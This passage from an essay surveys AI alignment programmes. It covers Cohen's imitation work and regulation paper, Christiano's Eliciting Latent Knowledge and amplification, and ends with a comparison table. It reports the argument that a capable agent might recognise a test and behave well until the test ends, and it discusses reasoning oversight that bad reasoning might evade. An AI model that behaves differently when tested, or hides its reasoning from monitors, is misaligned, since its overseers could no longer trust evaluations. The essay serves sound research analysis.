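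This proposal restates the safety aim but drops the human-level limit on ability, since the expected performance is "decently-superhuman". It is more useful than the original to anyone who wants a system to outperform its demonstrator, but it will remain theoretical until someone builds a practical version of the imitator.

Cohen has also worked on regulation. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in Science in 2024, he, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two colleagues argued that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. They argued that tests wouldn't be enough, because such an agent might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Since this would undermine any law that relies on measuring a finished system's ability, they recommended controls on the resources needed to build such agents.

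Paul Christiano's work moved in another direction after he left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. Later that year, he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* there, on how to train a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. They considered having people use AI assistants to improve their own understanding until they could judge the model, an approach that resembles amplification. They objected that training might give a model useful knowledge faster than people could discover it through science, even with such help.

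So Hugh and his copies might spend a million hours asking careful questions about a bridge and still miss something that a trained network has learned from data. This objection shows why human-like reasoning in each part may not be enough to oversee a network that learned in some other way, though people could still use amplification to judge everything they can work out.

In a 2023 essay on sharing information about language models' abilities, Christiano still argued that agents which work through steps people can understand are a relatively safe way to reach a given level of ability. This argument keeps the premise about inspection but doesn't require every part to be a copy of one person. His change of focus is only indirect evidence that he lost confidence in amplification, because a researcher can leave a problem without thinking it hopeless.

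| Programme | Premise kept | Premise dropped | Verdict | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive emulation | A limit on ability, which ControlAI seeks through law | Human-like reasoning and inspection of the parts | Engineering abandoned, limit on ability restated | Strong for the closure, weak for its causes |
| Process supervision at Ought and Elicit | Steps that users can inspect | That developers would build the most capable systems from such steps | Narrowed | Moderate, since the product continued while developers adopted outcome rewards |
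| Externalized reasoning oversight | Inspection of written reasoning | That bad reasoning couldn't go undetected | Restated with a weaker guarantee | Strong, since the 2025 paper makes the case directly |
| Formal online imitation | Avoiding what the demonstrator would never do | Human-level ability | Restated as a limit on reward training | Strong for the change of aim, but only theoretical for the method |
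| HCH and iterated amplification | Steps that people can understand and judge | That assisted human reasoning can recover everything a model knows | Narrowed | Weak to moderate, since it rests partly on a change of research focus |
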